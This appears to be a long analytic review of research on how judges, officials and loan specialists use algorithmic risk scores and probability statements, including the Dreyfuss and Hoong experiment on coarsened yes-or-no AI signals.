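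Some judges clearly gave the score little weight. *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's judges, quotes one who paid very little attention to it and added, "I also don't go to psychics". In 2016, 42% of low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence, and the rate varied extremely widely between judges and between judicial circuits. Not all of this variation reflects judges' views of the score. A strong majority of the judges surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment, and a judge with nowhere to send an offender may override the recommendation even if they accept it. Prosecutors also negotiate many of the sentences that judges approve.

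Stevenson and Doleac separately examined the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cutoff. These judges still used their discretion to protect young defendants, but introducing the score raised Black defendants' chance of incarceration in their courts by about four percentage points relative to white defendants' (p < 0.10). They found no such change statewide.

### Bail judges compared at the same release rate

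*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; journal version 2025) covers 62 judges and 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. Bail is a cleaner test because the law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges saw two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

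Some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, so comparing their misconduct rates directly would confuse leniency with skill. The researchers instead compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest scores. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking but wants a different release rate will do as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

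The same reasoning applies to probability weighting. A judge who treats a 10% risk as 17% and a 20% risk as 26% still considers the defendant with the 20% risk more dangerous, and so would detain people in the same order as a judge who doesn't distort the probabilities. If a judge applies the same weighting and threshold to everyone, however unusual they are, only a different ranking can make the judge look worse than the algorithm here.

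By this measure, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

These estimates depend on how detained defendants would have behaved, which nobody observed. The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so the researchers could plot each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extend the line to a judge who releases everyone. If they had not used this random assignment, they could have concluded only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

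The extended line implies a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, compared with 15.9% for those whom judges released. Since judges released 83%, the detained defendants would have had a rate of only about 9%, which would mean the judges chose remarkably badly. But if the true overall rate were one standard error higher, at 15.7%, the rate for detained defendants would be almost 15%. The comparison with random release is therefore much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, which held up when the line was extended in several other ways.

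Judges may have ranked defendants differently because they used private information badly, or because they distrusted the score and fell back on a worse ranking of their own. Different aims, such as a focus on violent crime or leniency toward the young as in Virginia, are a less likely explanation. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, as did at least 74% within every group examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. Misjudging defendants' finances also plays a part. Judges often set bail, and the study counts defendants who do not pay as detained, so a judge who misjudges what someone can pay may detain a person they meant to release.

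### What distinguished the better judges

The judges' performance was fairly stable. After a correction for noise, the correlation between a judge's results in the first and second halves of their cases was 0.64. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation and legal training did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear result among several characteristics. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and at similar risk scores, so a court that monitored only override rates could not identify them.

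Angelova and colleagues argue that the difference comes from private information. They trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the data that the algorithm used, and the two groups' predicted decisions performed almost identically. The better judges' actual decisions did better than their predicted ones, while the other judges' did worse. This is partly circular, because the researchers had sorted the judges by how well their actual decisions turned out, and a lucky judge would also beat the prediction. The stability of the results over time suggests that luck does not fully explain them, but it does not show what the better judges knew.

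A more direct test measured how judges' release rates changed after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next, unrelated defendant, yet release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts, then recovered. The rate fell by 5.6 points among the worse judges and did not change among the better ones, though the difference between the groups is only borderline significant. The judges may have temporarily overestimated the risk, or they may have estimated it as before but become more afraid of a mistake.

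### When a mistake becomes more or less costly

Elections change the stakes for judges without providing new information about defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. There is no obvious reason for a judge to trust the algorithm more for a few weeks, so it is more likely that releasing the wrong person would have had worse consequences for the judge at that time.

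A recommendation can also reduce the blame a judge expects for a mistake. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions did not. Albright suggests that judges felt less exposed to blame when they could point to the recommendation. Judges may also have used it to interpret the score, for instance to learn that a 3 counts as low.

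Virginia's separate risk tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, but after its introduction, the share of people convicted of rape who were incarcerated fell by five percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, as several judges had told them.

### Weighing risk against other aims

Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested whether seeing a risk assessment changes both how people estimate risk and how much it matters to their decisions. In their 2021 experiment, reported in *Algorithmic risk assessments can alter human decision-making processes in high-stakes government contexts*, 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans.

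To separate the two effects, Green and Chen related participants' decisions to the risk they perceived. Suppose two people both think a defendant has a 40% chance of misconduct, but only one has seen an algorithm's assessment. If the one who saw it is more likely to detain the defendant, their risk estimates can't explain the difference. Green and Chen found that, when shown the assessment, participants deciding on pretrial release responded more strongly to increases in perceived risk, and those deciding on loans became more averse to risk in general.

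In weighting-function terms, the first change resembles a steeper curve and the second a higher one, though a lower threshold would look the same as a higher curve. The steeper response could also come from measurement error. If researchers measure perceived risk with error, decisions will seem to depend on it less than they do. An assessment that brought people's estimates closer together could reduce this error and make the response look steeper, even if nobody's priorities had changed. Judges, who weigh these aims for a living, also might not shift as the public did.

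### Rejecting an AI's accusation

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements about events such as car accidents were true. Each person rated ten statements on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), after seeing a fictitious AI's rating on the same scale. Half the statements were lies. The researchers told participants that the AI was either 54% or 89% accurate, and varied its confidence from one statement to the next.

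Participants' answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's when it called a statement a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it called a statement true (a standardized difference of 0.55). The gap between participants and the AI grew as the AI's accusations became more confident. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to confident accusations.

A simpler account fits the averages, in which people multiply the AI's distance from the midpoint by a fixed weight and add a constant lean towards "true". The AI's positions averaged about 25 points from the midpoint in either direction. The reported averages therefore imply that participants gave the 89% AI a weight of about 0.6 and the 54% AI about 0.4, with a lean of 7 points in both cases. With a weight of 0.6, an accusation at −45 leads to an answer of −20, a gap of 25 points, while one at −5 leads to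 +4, a gap of 9. The gap grows with the AI's confidence even though the person applies the same rule to every accusation.

On this account, distrust explains how much weight participants gave the AI's estimates. That weight fell when the AI was less accurate. Their lean toward judging people truthful did not change, and it could come from a belief that most people tell the truth or from reluctance to accuse someone wrongly. Participants who thought they could outperform the AI also deviated from it more (a correlation of 0.34), which points to distrust.

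The study's design made errors equally common at every confidence level, so a "very confident" accusation was no more reliable than an "indecisive" one. The 54% AI's average position of 25 corresponds to a probability of 75%, far above its accuracy, so participants should have discounted its confidence more than they did. The 89% AI was underconfident, so participants should have given more extreme answers than it displayed.

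Participants with the 89% AI could tell a true statement from a false one 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. As with the bail judges, neither a fixed discount nor a constant lean can explain this loss, because neither would change the order in which someone ranks the statements. The loss must come from participants' own readings of the statements, which led them to move some statements up or down the scale for poor reasons. Participants had no money at stake and did not know what would happen to anyone they accused. Paying them for accuracy and varying the penalty for a false accusation would show how much of their lean towards "true" reflects how honest they think people are, and how much reflects how bad they think each kind of error is.

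## Policymakers given probabilities in numbers or words

Elected politicians and security officials also act on other people's estimates of risk, which often reach them as words such as "likely" instead of numbers. In the main experiments on how they respond, the probabilities came from the researchers or from human analysts in the stories participants read, not from AI. None of these experiments measured an official's weighting function or conservatism and then observed how the same official used an AI. The experiments can still show what kinds of error officials make, but the effects may differ in size when the estimates come from AI, since merely attributing a test result to AI made the Danish doctors respond to it 41% less.

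### Politicians and the public

Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament well-known gambles with real payoffs, as well as hypothetical political decisions. The politicians departed from expected utility theory, under which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Their choices deviated in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people's. Vis and Stolwijk, in *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, report that the comparison group was made up of students, and that the politicians were less prone to overweight very small probabilities and underweight very large ones. A display that corrected for the students' distortions would therefore overcorrect for these politicians.

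*How politicians make decisions under risk* reports a similar result. Its tests included one for the reversal that Kamada and colleagues looked for with AI, in the choices between $3,000 and $4,000. The politicians violated expected utility theory but appeared more rational than students.

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), by contrast, found in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* that politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were "as or more subject" to common anomalies in decision-making than other people. One task used a well-known problem about a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. In its classic form, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Some participants read about the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved. According to the study's *Supporting Materials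 for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41% of politicians chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 80% when they read about deaths. Among citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%, so the change in wording had about the same effect on both groups.

The disease problem cannot isolate probability weighting, so this finding does not contradict the Dutch result. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, with the parameter set to 0.71, a two-thirds chance that everyone dies counts as only 57%, which makes the gamble more attractive in the version about deaths. But people who take more risks to avoid losses would also find the gamble more attractive in that version, however they weigh probabilities. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that a similar change of wording altered the risk preferences of 440 local politicians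 in the United States. Either explanation could also account for that result.

Vis and Stolwijk also summarize a meta-analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, in which experimental effects among elites usually did not differ significantly from those among the public. Differences in the two groups' attitudes arose mostly because elites were older, better educated and more often male. So politicians probably distort probabilities in the usual direction. They may do so less than students, but students don't represent the public well.

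### A rescue mission in words or percentages

Critics of numbers in intelligence reports often argue that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and so encourages rash action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with 407 officials at two US military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel, and about 3,000 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants read about proposed actions such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some saw the probabilities as words and others saw percentages. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the action and for waiting until they had more information.

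Percentages did not encourage rash action in any group. The online participants supported the actions less when they saw percentages, by 0.45 points on average. The 199 officials at Air University read only one version of the hostage story. Their support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting was about a point higher with percentages. But among the 208 officials at the National War College, who read all three stories, percentages lowered support by 0.10 points, which was not significant. Their support dropped significantly in only one of the nine combinations of story and version, the same version of the hostage story that the Air University officials read. The evidence that percentages make officials more cautious therefore comes almost entirely from one story.

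Participants were slightly more confident in their decisions when given percentages, though the difference was not significant. This counts against the idea that the numbers simply confused them.

A more serious problem is that the words and the percentages may not have described the same mission. The researchers took the percentages from a scale that divides 0% to 100% into seven equal parts, one for each term. The table compares these percentages with how people usually interpret the same words, according to a review by Mosteller and Youtz that Friedman and colleagues cite.

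| Event in the hostage story | Words | Percentage shown | Usual reading of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the suspected site | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If they are there, soldiers can rescue them alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| US soldiers are wounded or killed | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Civilians are wounded or killed | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

The rescue succeeds only if the hostages are at the site and the soldiers can get them out. With the percentages, the chance of success is 52% (0.65 × 0.80), and the chance of harming civilians is 35%. Someone who read the words in their usual sense would put these chances at about 59% and 16%. Those odds are clearly better, so even a person who treats words and numbers alike would have reason to support the mission more. The participants who read words also saw the seven terms in order, which may have moved their reading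 of "unlikely" closer to 35%. Asking them what number they had in mind would have shown whether it did.

Percentages may also make people more cautious because people can multiply them. "Likely" and "very likely" both sound encouraging, and a reader may not notice that a mission that depends on both has little better than an even chance of success. If the officials were more cautious because they saw this, their caution was an improvement. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the officials considered the risks more carefully or were just reluctant to act on numbers.

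### Officials who state their own probabilities

Software that combines an overseer's judgement with an AI's would need the overseer to state a probability. Friedman and colleagues' second experiment suggests that officials may do this less accurately in numbers than in words. The War College officials answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or the seven terms. After the researchers converted both kinds of answer to a common scale, the average squared error was 14% higher for officials who used percentages than for those who used the terms.

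The percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for the words. Officials who used numbers showed more over-extremity, which means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than one's accuracy justifies. The problem was concentrated among the least accurate officials. Among the more accurate half, words and numbers did not differ significantly.

Part of the gap depends on how the researchers scored the words. The scale officials had to use defined "remote" as any chance up to 14%, but an official who thinks "remote" means 3% will avoid the word for a 10% chance. The official then appears suitably cautious because they misunderstood the scale. When the researchers scored the words by their usual meanings, the gap fell to 6%.

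Over-extremity seems fairly easy to reduce. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found overconfidence among 1,894 national security officials, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

An official can state probabilities that are too extreme and still give high probabilities too little weight when making decisions. They might say "95%" when their knowledge justifies 80%, and then treat an AI's estimate of 95% as if it were 86%, the weight given by Tversky and Kahneman's curve. Training this official to state less extreme probabilities would not necessarily change how they acted on the AI's estimates.

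### The intelligence and climate scales

Several official bodies have tried to prevent misunderstandings by giving each probability term a numerical range. American intelligence analysts use the scale in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) also describes a British military intelligence scale and presents another set of ranges, derived from how American survey participants used the words.

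| Term | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence | IPCC | Ho and colleagues' survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | Above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | Above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | Below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Below 10% ("highly unlikely") | Below 10% | 0–15% |

An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" to an American analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale. An official who acts only when the chance is above 90% can act on the IPCC's "very likely" but not on the American analyst's, and will make mistakes if they confuse the two. If an AI reported risks in words, its developers would have to choose one of these scales, and readers would need to know which one.

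The American scale also stops at 1% and 99%, so it has no term for a 0.1% risk. For a disaster, the difference between 0.1% and 1% can matter more than the difference between 50% and 60%. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything below 1%.

Directive 203 separates likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate, and forbids analysts from combining the two in one sentence. The distinction helps officials decide whether to wait for more information. Thin evidence gives them more reason to wait, because new information is more likely to change the estimate. If they have to decide now, a 60% chance may call for the same action whether the evidence is thin or excellent. An AI that displays only "60%" does not show them how good the evidence is.

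A scale also helps only if analysts use it. A former practitioner who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that "likely" in an intelligence report may not have its official meaning.

### How people read the official terms

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 people from a university community read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that the report's authors meant. Of those who saw the sentences without guidance, only 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%. The figure was 6% among those who could open the official table with a click. Best estimates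 varied widely between people, and most people ranked at least some of the terms in the wrong order.

The wording of the sentences probably caused some of the errors. To get enough "unlikely" statements, the researchers added a "not" to several sentences. Participants read, for example, that it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent, and anyone who overlooked the "not" would have given a high probability. This may help explain why people did worse with "very unlikely" than with "very likely".

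*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One randomly chosen group had the official table, while another saw the range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The figures below show the percentage of best estimates that fell within the official range.

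| Term | With the table | With the range beside the term |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

Printing the range also helped people distinguish the terms and made interpretations more similar across languages. This helps an international body because *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the official ranges than British readers' were, and varied more.

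Still, almost two-thirds of the estimates for "very likely" were outside the official range even when the sentence itself stated that range in numbers. The people who gave these estimates can hardly have misunderstood the phrase. Some may have distrusted the sentence and reported their own view of the climate instead of its intended meaning. Others may have answered carelessly, which could easily put them outside a range that covers only the top ten points of the scale. The survey results can't distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters for AI because a clearer display will help an overseer who misreads an estimate, but not one who understands it and doesn't believe it.

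These participants were members of the public, and policymakers may read the terms more accurately. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none "raised any serious objection". But an official who thinks "very likely" means 75% has no reason to object, because the sentence makes sense to them.

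Ho and colleagues tried changing the ranges to fit how readers understood the terms. British and Australian participants' estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges about a quarter of the time, and within ranges derived from the American survey 40–50% of the time. The new ranges were only slightly easier to hit by chance. Random answers would fall within the IPCC's ranges for these four terms about 22% of the time, and within the survey-based ranges in the table above 25% of the time. The researchers also derived ranges from the responses of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested them on 27 British analysts. These ranges again did better than the official scales.

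However, a scale that fits ordinary usage can be a poor guide to action. In the survey-based version, "likely" starts at 40%, so it includes events that will probably not happen. "Very likely" runs from 75% (odds of 3 to 1) to certainty, a range so wide that readers would learn less from the term, even though they would agree more on its meaning.

### The same number with different weights

Suppose analysts put the chance that a ship is carrying illegal weapons at 85%. Two ministers must decide whether to have it boarded. Both consider a mistaken boarding four times as bad as letting the weapons through, so each favours boarding only if the chance is above 80%. The analysts' report says it is "very likely" that the weapons are on board. One minister takes this to mean 90% and favours boarding, while the other takes it to mean 75% and does not.

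Printing the American range, 80–95%, beside the term would help, but readers could still take it to mean odds anywhere from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1. The IPCC can often give only a range, but an AI usually has a single number. If the report gives that number as 85%, both ministers can start from the same figure.

The ministers may still disagree. One may believe the 85% but underweight it, as the benefits official did with the AI's 90%, and so not order the boarding. That minister understands what the report means, so a dictionary of terms will not change the decision.

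The analysts could get this minister to act by writing "almost certain", which means 95–99% on the American scale, but the report would then be wrong. If analysts did this regularly, "almost certain" would come to include events with an 85% chance, and experienced readers would learn to discount it.

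## Loan specialists given a score or a yes-or-no signal

A scale that turns an 85% chance into "very likely" discards information, which only caused problems for the two ministers. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) argue in *Calibrated Coarsening* that discarding the right information can improve decisions. They show the overseer only whether an AI's score is above or below a cutoff, not the score itself.

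Coarsening, which replaces a continuous score with a few categories, is already common. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored US mortgage companies, have automated systems that sort loan applications into categories such as "Refer" and "Ineligible". The box on Virginia's sentencing forms did much the same. Dreyfuss and Hoong add a rule for choosing the cutoff. Their signal is always true, unlike a display that shows 97% when the AI's estimate is 90%.

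### How less information can help

Suppose a bank loses as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, so it should approve any applicant whose probability of repaying is above 50%. The AI has already used everything in the application, so the loan officer should follow it. Instead, the officer averages the AI's score with their own estimate. For one applicant, the officer's own estimate is 30%.

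| AI score | Right decision | Officer's belief after seeing the score | Decision with the score | Decision with "above 50%" or "below 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Deny | 33% | Deny | Deny |
| 45% | Deny | 38% | Deny | Deny |
| 55% | Approve | 43% | Deny (wrong) | Approve |
| 65% | Approve | 48% | Deny (wrong) | Approve |
| 75% | Approve | 53% | Approve | Approve |
| 85% | Approve | 58% | Approve | Approve |
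| 95% | Approve | 63% | Approve | Approve |

An officer who learns only that the score is above 50% cannot tell whether it is 55% or 95%. If all scores are equally common, those above 50% average 75%. This brings the officer's belief to 53%, so they approve. The signal groups scores that would lead the officer to the wrong decision, if shown exactly, with higher scores that would lead them to the right one.

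Pooling can also do harm. If the officer's own estimate were 20%, they would approve after seeing a score of 85% or 95%. An "above 50%" signal would raise their estimate only to 48%, so they would deny every applicant. A cutoff of 70% would work better here because scores above it average 85%, which would raise the officer's estimate to 53%. They would then approve applicants with scores of 75%, 85% and 95%.

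Dreyfuss and Hoong prove a general version of this. If the designer knows what a biased overseer thinks of a case, some yes-or-no signal always leads to better decisions than the full score. The proof covers most kinds of bias. It mainly assumes that a higher score never lowers the person's belief, and that their belief after a yes or a no is some average of the beliefs they would have had after seeing the scores grouped under that answer.

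### Where to put the cutoff

A bank does not know what each officer thinks of each applicant, so it may have to use the same cutoff for everyone. Dreyfuss and Hoong would set it at the score where someone who knew nothing else about the applicant should switch from denying to approving. If wrongly approving and wrongly denying a loan cost the same, that score is 50%. If a bad loan cost four times what a good one earned, it would be 80%. This cutoff depends on the costs of the errors, not on the officers' biases. Virginia instead set its cutoff to pick out the least risky quarter of offenders, which need not reflect any judgment about how serious each kind of error is.

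This cutoff is close to the best single cutoff under two main conditions. The first is that moving it slightly has little effect on which officers follow the signal. In the example, officers follow the signal when their own estimate is 25–75%. Raising the cutoff to 60% changes that range to 20–70%, because "above" becomes more persuasive and "below" less so. This shift has little effect if few officers have estimates near either end of the range.

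The other condition is that the cases in which officers follow the signal must resemble the rest. If officers overruled the AI mainly to reject bad risks it had missed, the remaining applicants would be better risks than their scores indicated, and the best cutoff would be lower. This condition holds whenever officers have no information that the AI lacks.

The result only compares cutoffs, so it does not show that a yes-or-no signal beats the full score when the designer cannot see the officers' estimates. The signal helps the officer at 30% but harms the one at 20%, and which effect is larger depends on how common such cases are. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore ran an experiment.

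### The experiment

In October and early November 2024, 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience judged real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. For each application, they saw the loan amount, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in their job. The AI was trained on about 300,000 applications and had access to all of these details. Before starting, the specialists read how often applicants repay and how well the AI predicts repayment.

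After ten practice cases, each specialist judged ten applications in each of five arms, in random order. They earned ten cents for every correct approval or denial, so the payment rule implied a cutoff of 50%. The study included cutoffs of 30% and 70% for comparison.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| The AI's score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
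| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% signal raised accuracy by 4 percentage points over the full score and by 6 over no AI. It also cut the average decision time by about 7% compared with the full score, to 43 seconds. Even with the best signal, the specialists were much less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 82% of the time. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time.

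Dreyfuss and Hoong preregistered their prediction that the 50% signal would do best, which makes the result more convincing, but the evidence that it beats the full score is only moderate. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, and it falls to 2.9 points after adjustment for which applications appeared in each arm. Among the 96 specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted difference was 1.8 points and not statistically significant. The regression statistics also imply that the whole experiment used only about 50 different applications, so another set might give a noticeably different result.

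### Why the 50% signal worked

The specialists also stated the probability that each applicant would repay. Most approved applicants when this was above 50% and denied them when it was below, so their mistakes came mainly from their beliefs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about overseers like the benefits official who believed the AI's 90% but gave it too little weight in the decision.

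The gain was largest for applicants with scores between 34% and 66%, where accuracy was 58% with the score and 66% with the signal. For other applicants, the gain was about three points. This fits pooling, which should help most when the score alone is weak evidence.

Some results also suggest that pooling can do harm. When specialists' own estimate was 33% or lower, they approved 15% of applicants after seeing the score but only 9% after seeing the signal. A very high score can apparently persuade some pessimists when "above 50%" does not, although the difference could be chance. Accuracy for these applicants was between 58% and 59% whether specialists saw the score, the signal or no AI output.

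Another explanation is that people read "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50" as a recommendation. The other two cutoffs used the same wording and did not help, so the wording alone does not explain the benefit. Specialists also approved more applicants after a "yes" when the cutoff was higher, so they paid some attention to what the signal meant. But a category may still help because it is easier to use. Graeber, Roth and Sammon examine this idea in *Coarse Categories in a Complex World*, using stock market reactions to company earnings. They hypothesize that people rely more on simple categories when a decision is harder.

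An experimental arm that showed both the score and the category would help separate these explanations. If specialists did as well with "82%, above the cutoff" as with the category alone, the bank would not need to hide the score.

### When the specialist knows something the AI does not

The specialists' own estimates did not help predict repayment once the AI's score was known. Anything that made them follow the AI more closely would therefore have improved their decisions, and a bank in this position would do best to let the AI decide. But Dreyfuss and Hoong say that legal liability and fair-lending rules often keep a person in charge. They also expect human estimates to become redundant more often as AI systems gain access to the information people use.

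Some loan officers seem to make better lending decisions than an algorithm would. The World Economic Forum (2014) published an analysis of about 32,000 borrowers in which the average loan officer earned the lender more profit than an algorithm that used only recorded data, and the extra profit was three times the officer's pay. Current AI systems can use much more data than that algorithm did. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) described a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI. A signal designed to make those officers follow the AI might have made their decisions worse.

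Suppose an officer who reasons perfectly learns by phone that an applicant's employer is closing. If this is four times as common among people who default as among people who repay, and the AI's score does not account for it, the officer should divide the odds of repayment by four. A score of 55% then becomes 23%, and a score of 90% becomes 69%, so the officer should deny the first applicant and approve the second. If the officer knows only that the score is above 50%, they start from the average such score, 75%, arrive at 43% and deny both. The bank loses a good loan because the officer saw a coarser signal, and the officer had no bias for that signal to correct.

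In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people did add information. Participants judged whether statements were true and could search the web. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they were right about 62% of the time. The second stage compared several displays. Participants were right in 72.3% of cases when they saw the AI's full probability and 72.5% when they saw only three levels, which was no detectable difference. Without the AI's assessments, they were right in 68.9% of cases.

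This does not directly contradict the loan result, because the experiment showed the three levels as probabilities (24%, 57% and 81%) and did not include a yes-or-no signal. Agarwal and colleagues also calculate that showing the full probability would be best for accuracy, while a yes-or-no signal would be best for a designer who only wants people to follow the AI. In the loan study, following the AI was the same as being accurate.

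The calculation assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI conveys, not on whether that probability comes from one score or a pool of different scores. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this assumption fails when the person and the AI have overlapping information, as they did with the loans. In the fact-checking experiment, the overlap was small, and the first stage's predictions came within 1.6 points of the second stage's results.

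*Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) analyses an overseer who can pay for a further review of a case before deciding. The best categories then depend on when a review is worth paying for, and one category can include scores from both sides of the cutoff that would be used without a review. A bank might label both 40% and 60% "check further", although a signal with a 50% cutoff would separate them.

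### One cutoff for everyone or personal cutoffs

A specialist who tends to reject applicants and gives the AI little weight may need a "yes" that means "above 70%", while one who tends to approve may need a "no" that means "below 30%". Choosing a cutoff for each person requires estimating how they respond to each signal, and ten decisions per cutoff are very few for that. If a specialist's true accuracy were 70% with all three cutoffs, their highest observed accuracy would exceed that by about 12 points on average, through luck alone.

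Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore fit a hierarchical model to all the specialists together, estimating each person's general tendency to approve and weight on the AI's signal in each arm. In the model, a person approves when this tendency, their own estimate of the applicant, the weighted signal and random noise add up to more than zero. The researchers assume that these tendencies and weights vary around averages that depend on characteristics such as a specialist's background and answers to reasoning questions. When a person's ten decisions provide little information, the model's estimates for that person stay close to those for similar specialists.

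The model then predicts how each specialist would decide 1,000 further applications with each cutoff. It assigns the 50% cutoff to 55% of the specialists, the 70% cutoff to 30% and the 30% cutoff to 15%. This raises predicted accuracy by 2.5 points compared with using 50% for everyone, but no specialist had yet worked with a cutoff chosen this way.

A gain of 2.5 points across everyone means about 5.6 points for each reassigned specialist. On average, though, specialists did 7 points worse with the 70% signal than with the 50% signal. If the 30% of specialists assigned to the 70% signal would gain 5 or 6 points from it, the others would have to do about 13 points worse with it than with the 50% signal. Specialists could differ that much, but ten decisions per arm are weak evidence that they do.

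Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a trial, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, to test the prediction. They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan specialists, observe their decisions in a first stage, and then give half of them personal cutoffs, a quarter the 50% cutoff, and a quarter a display that had done well on average in the first stage. The registry entry, last updated in May 2025, contains no results. The only claim about personal policies in a later seminar abstract for *Calibrated Coarsening* is that they "can further improve outcomes".

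The fact-checking experiment suggests that the gain from tailoring may be small. Agarwal and colleagues could use comprehension questions, effort and accuracy on early statements to partly predict who would do well with the AI. But they calculated that a separate policy for each kind of participant would not improve accuracy much, because the best policy for the average participant is usually close to best for people who differ moderately from the average.

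Another approach is to let people choose, as the loan experiment did for each specialist's last two decisions. Sixty-nine specialists chose the full score, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal with a cutoff they set themselves, and 35 chose no AI. Among those who had done best with a yes-or-no signal, half chose the full score and only 31% chose a yes-or-no signal. This was not clearly a mistake, since they may have done best with that signal by luck. Those who chose a yes-or-no signal tended to set cutoffs above 50%, perhaps because lenders train their staff to look for clearly good applicants.

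### Who gained more

The clearest pattern concerned automation neglect. In a separate question, Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the specialists how likely a bicycle was to be defective after an inspector who is right 75% of the time had rejected it, and then asked the same about an equally accurate AI. The 36 specialists who trusted the AI most relative to the inspector were right about 74% of the time with both the full score and the 50% signal. The other 113 were right 69% of the time with the score and 75% with the signal. This fits the theory's prediction that the signal should help people who would otherwise give the AI too little weight.

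However, the published standard error for this difference is about half what the two groups' standard errors imply. With the larger error, the difference is only just significant, and the trait is one of about ten that the researchers examined.

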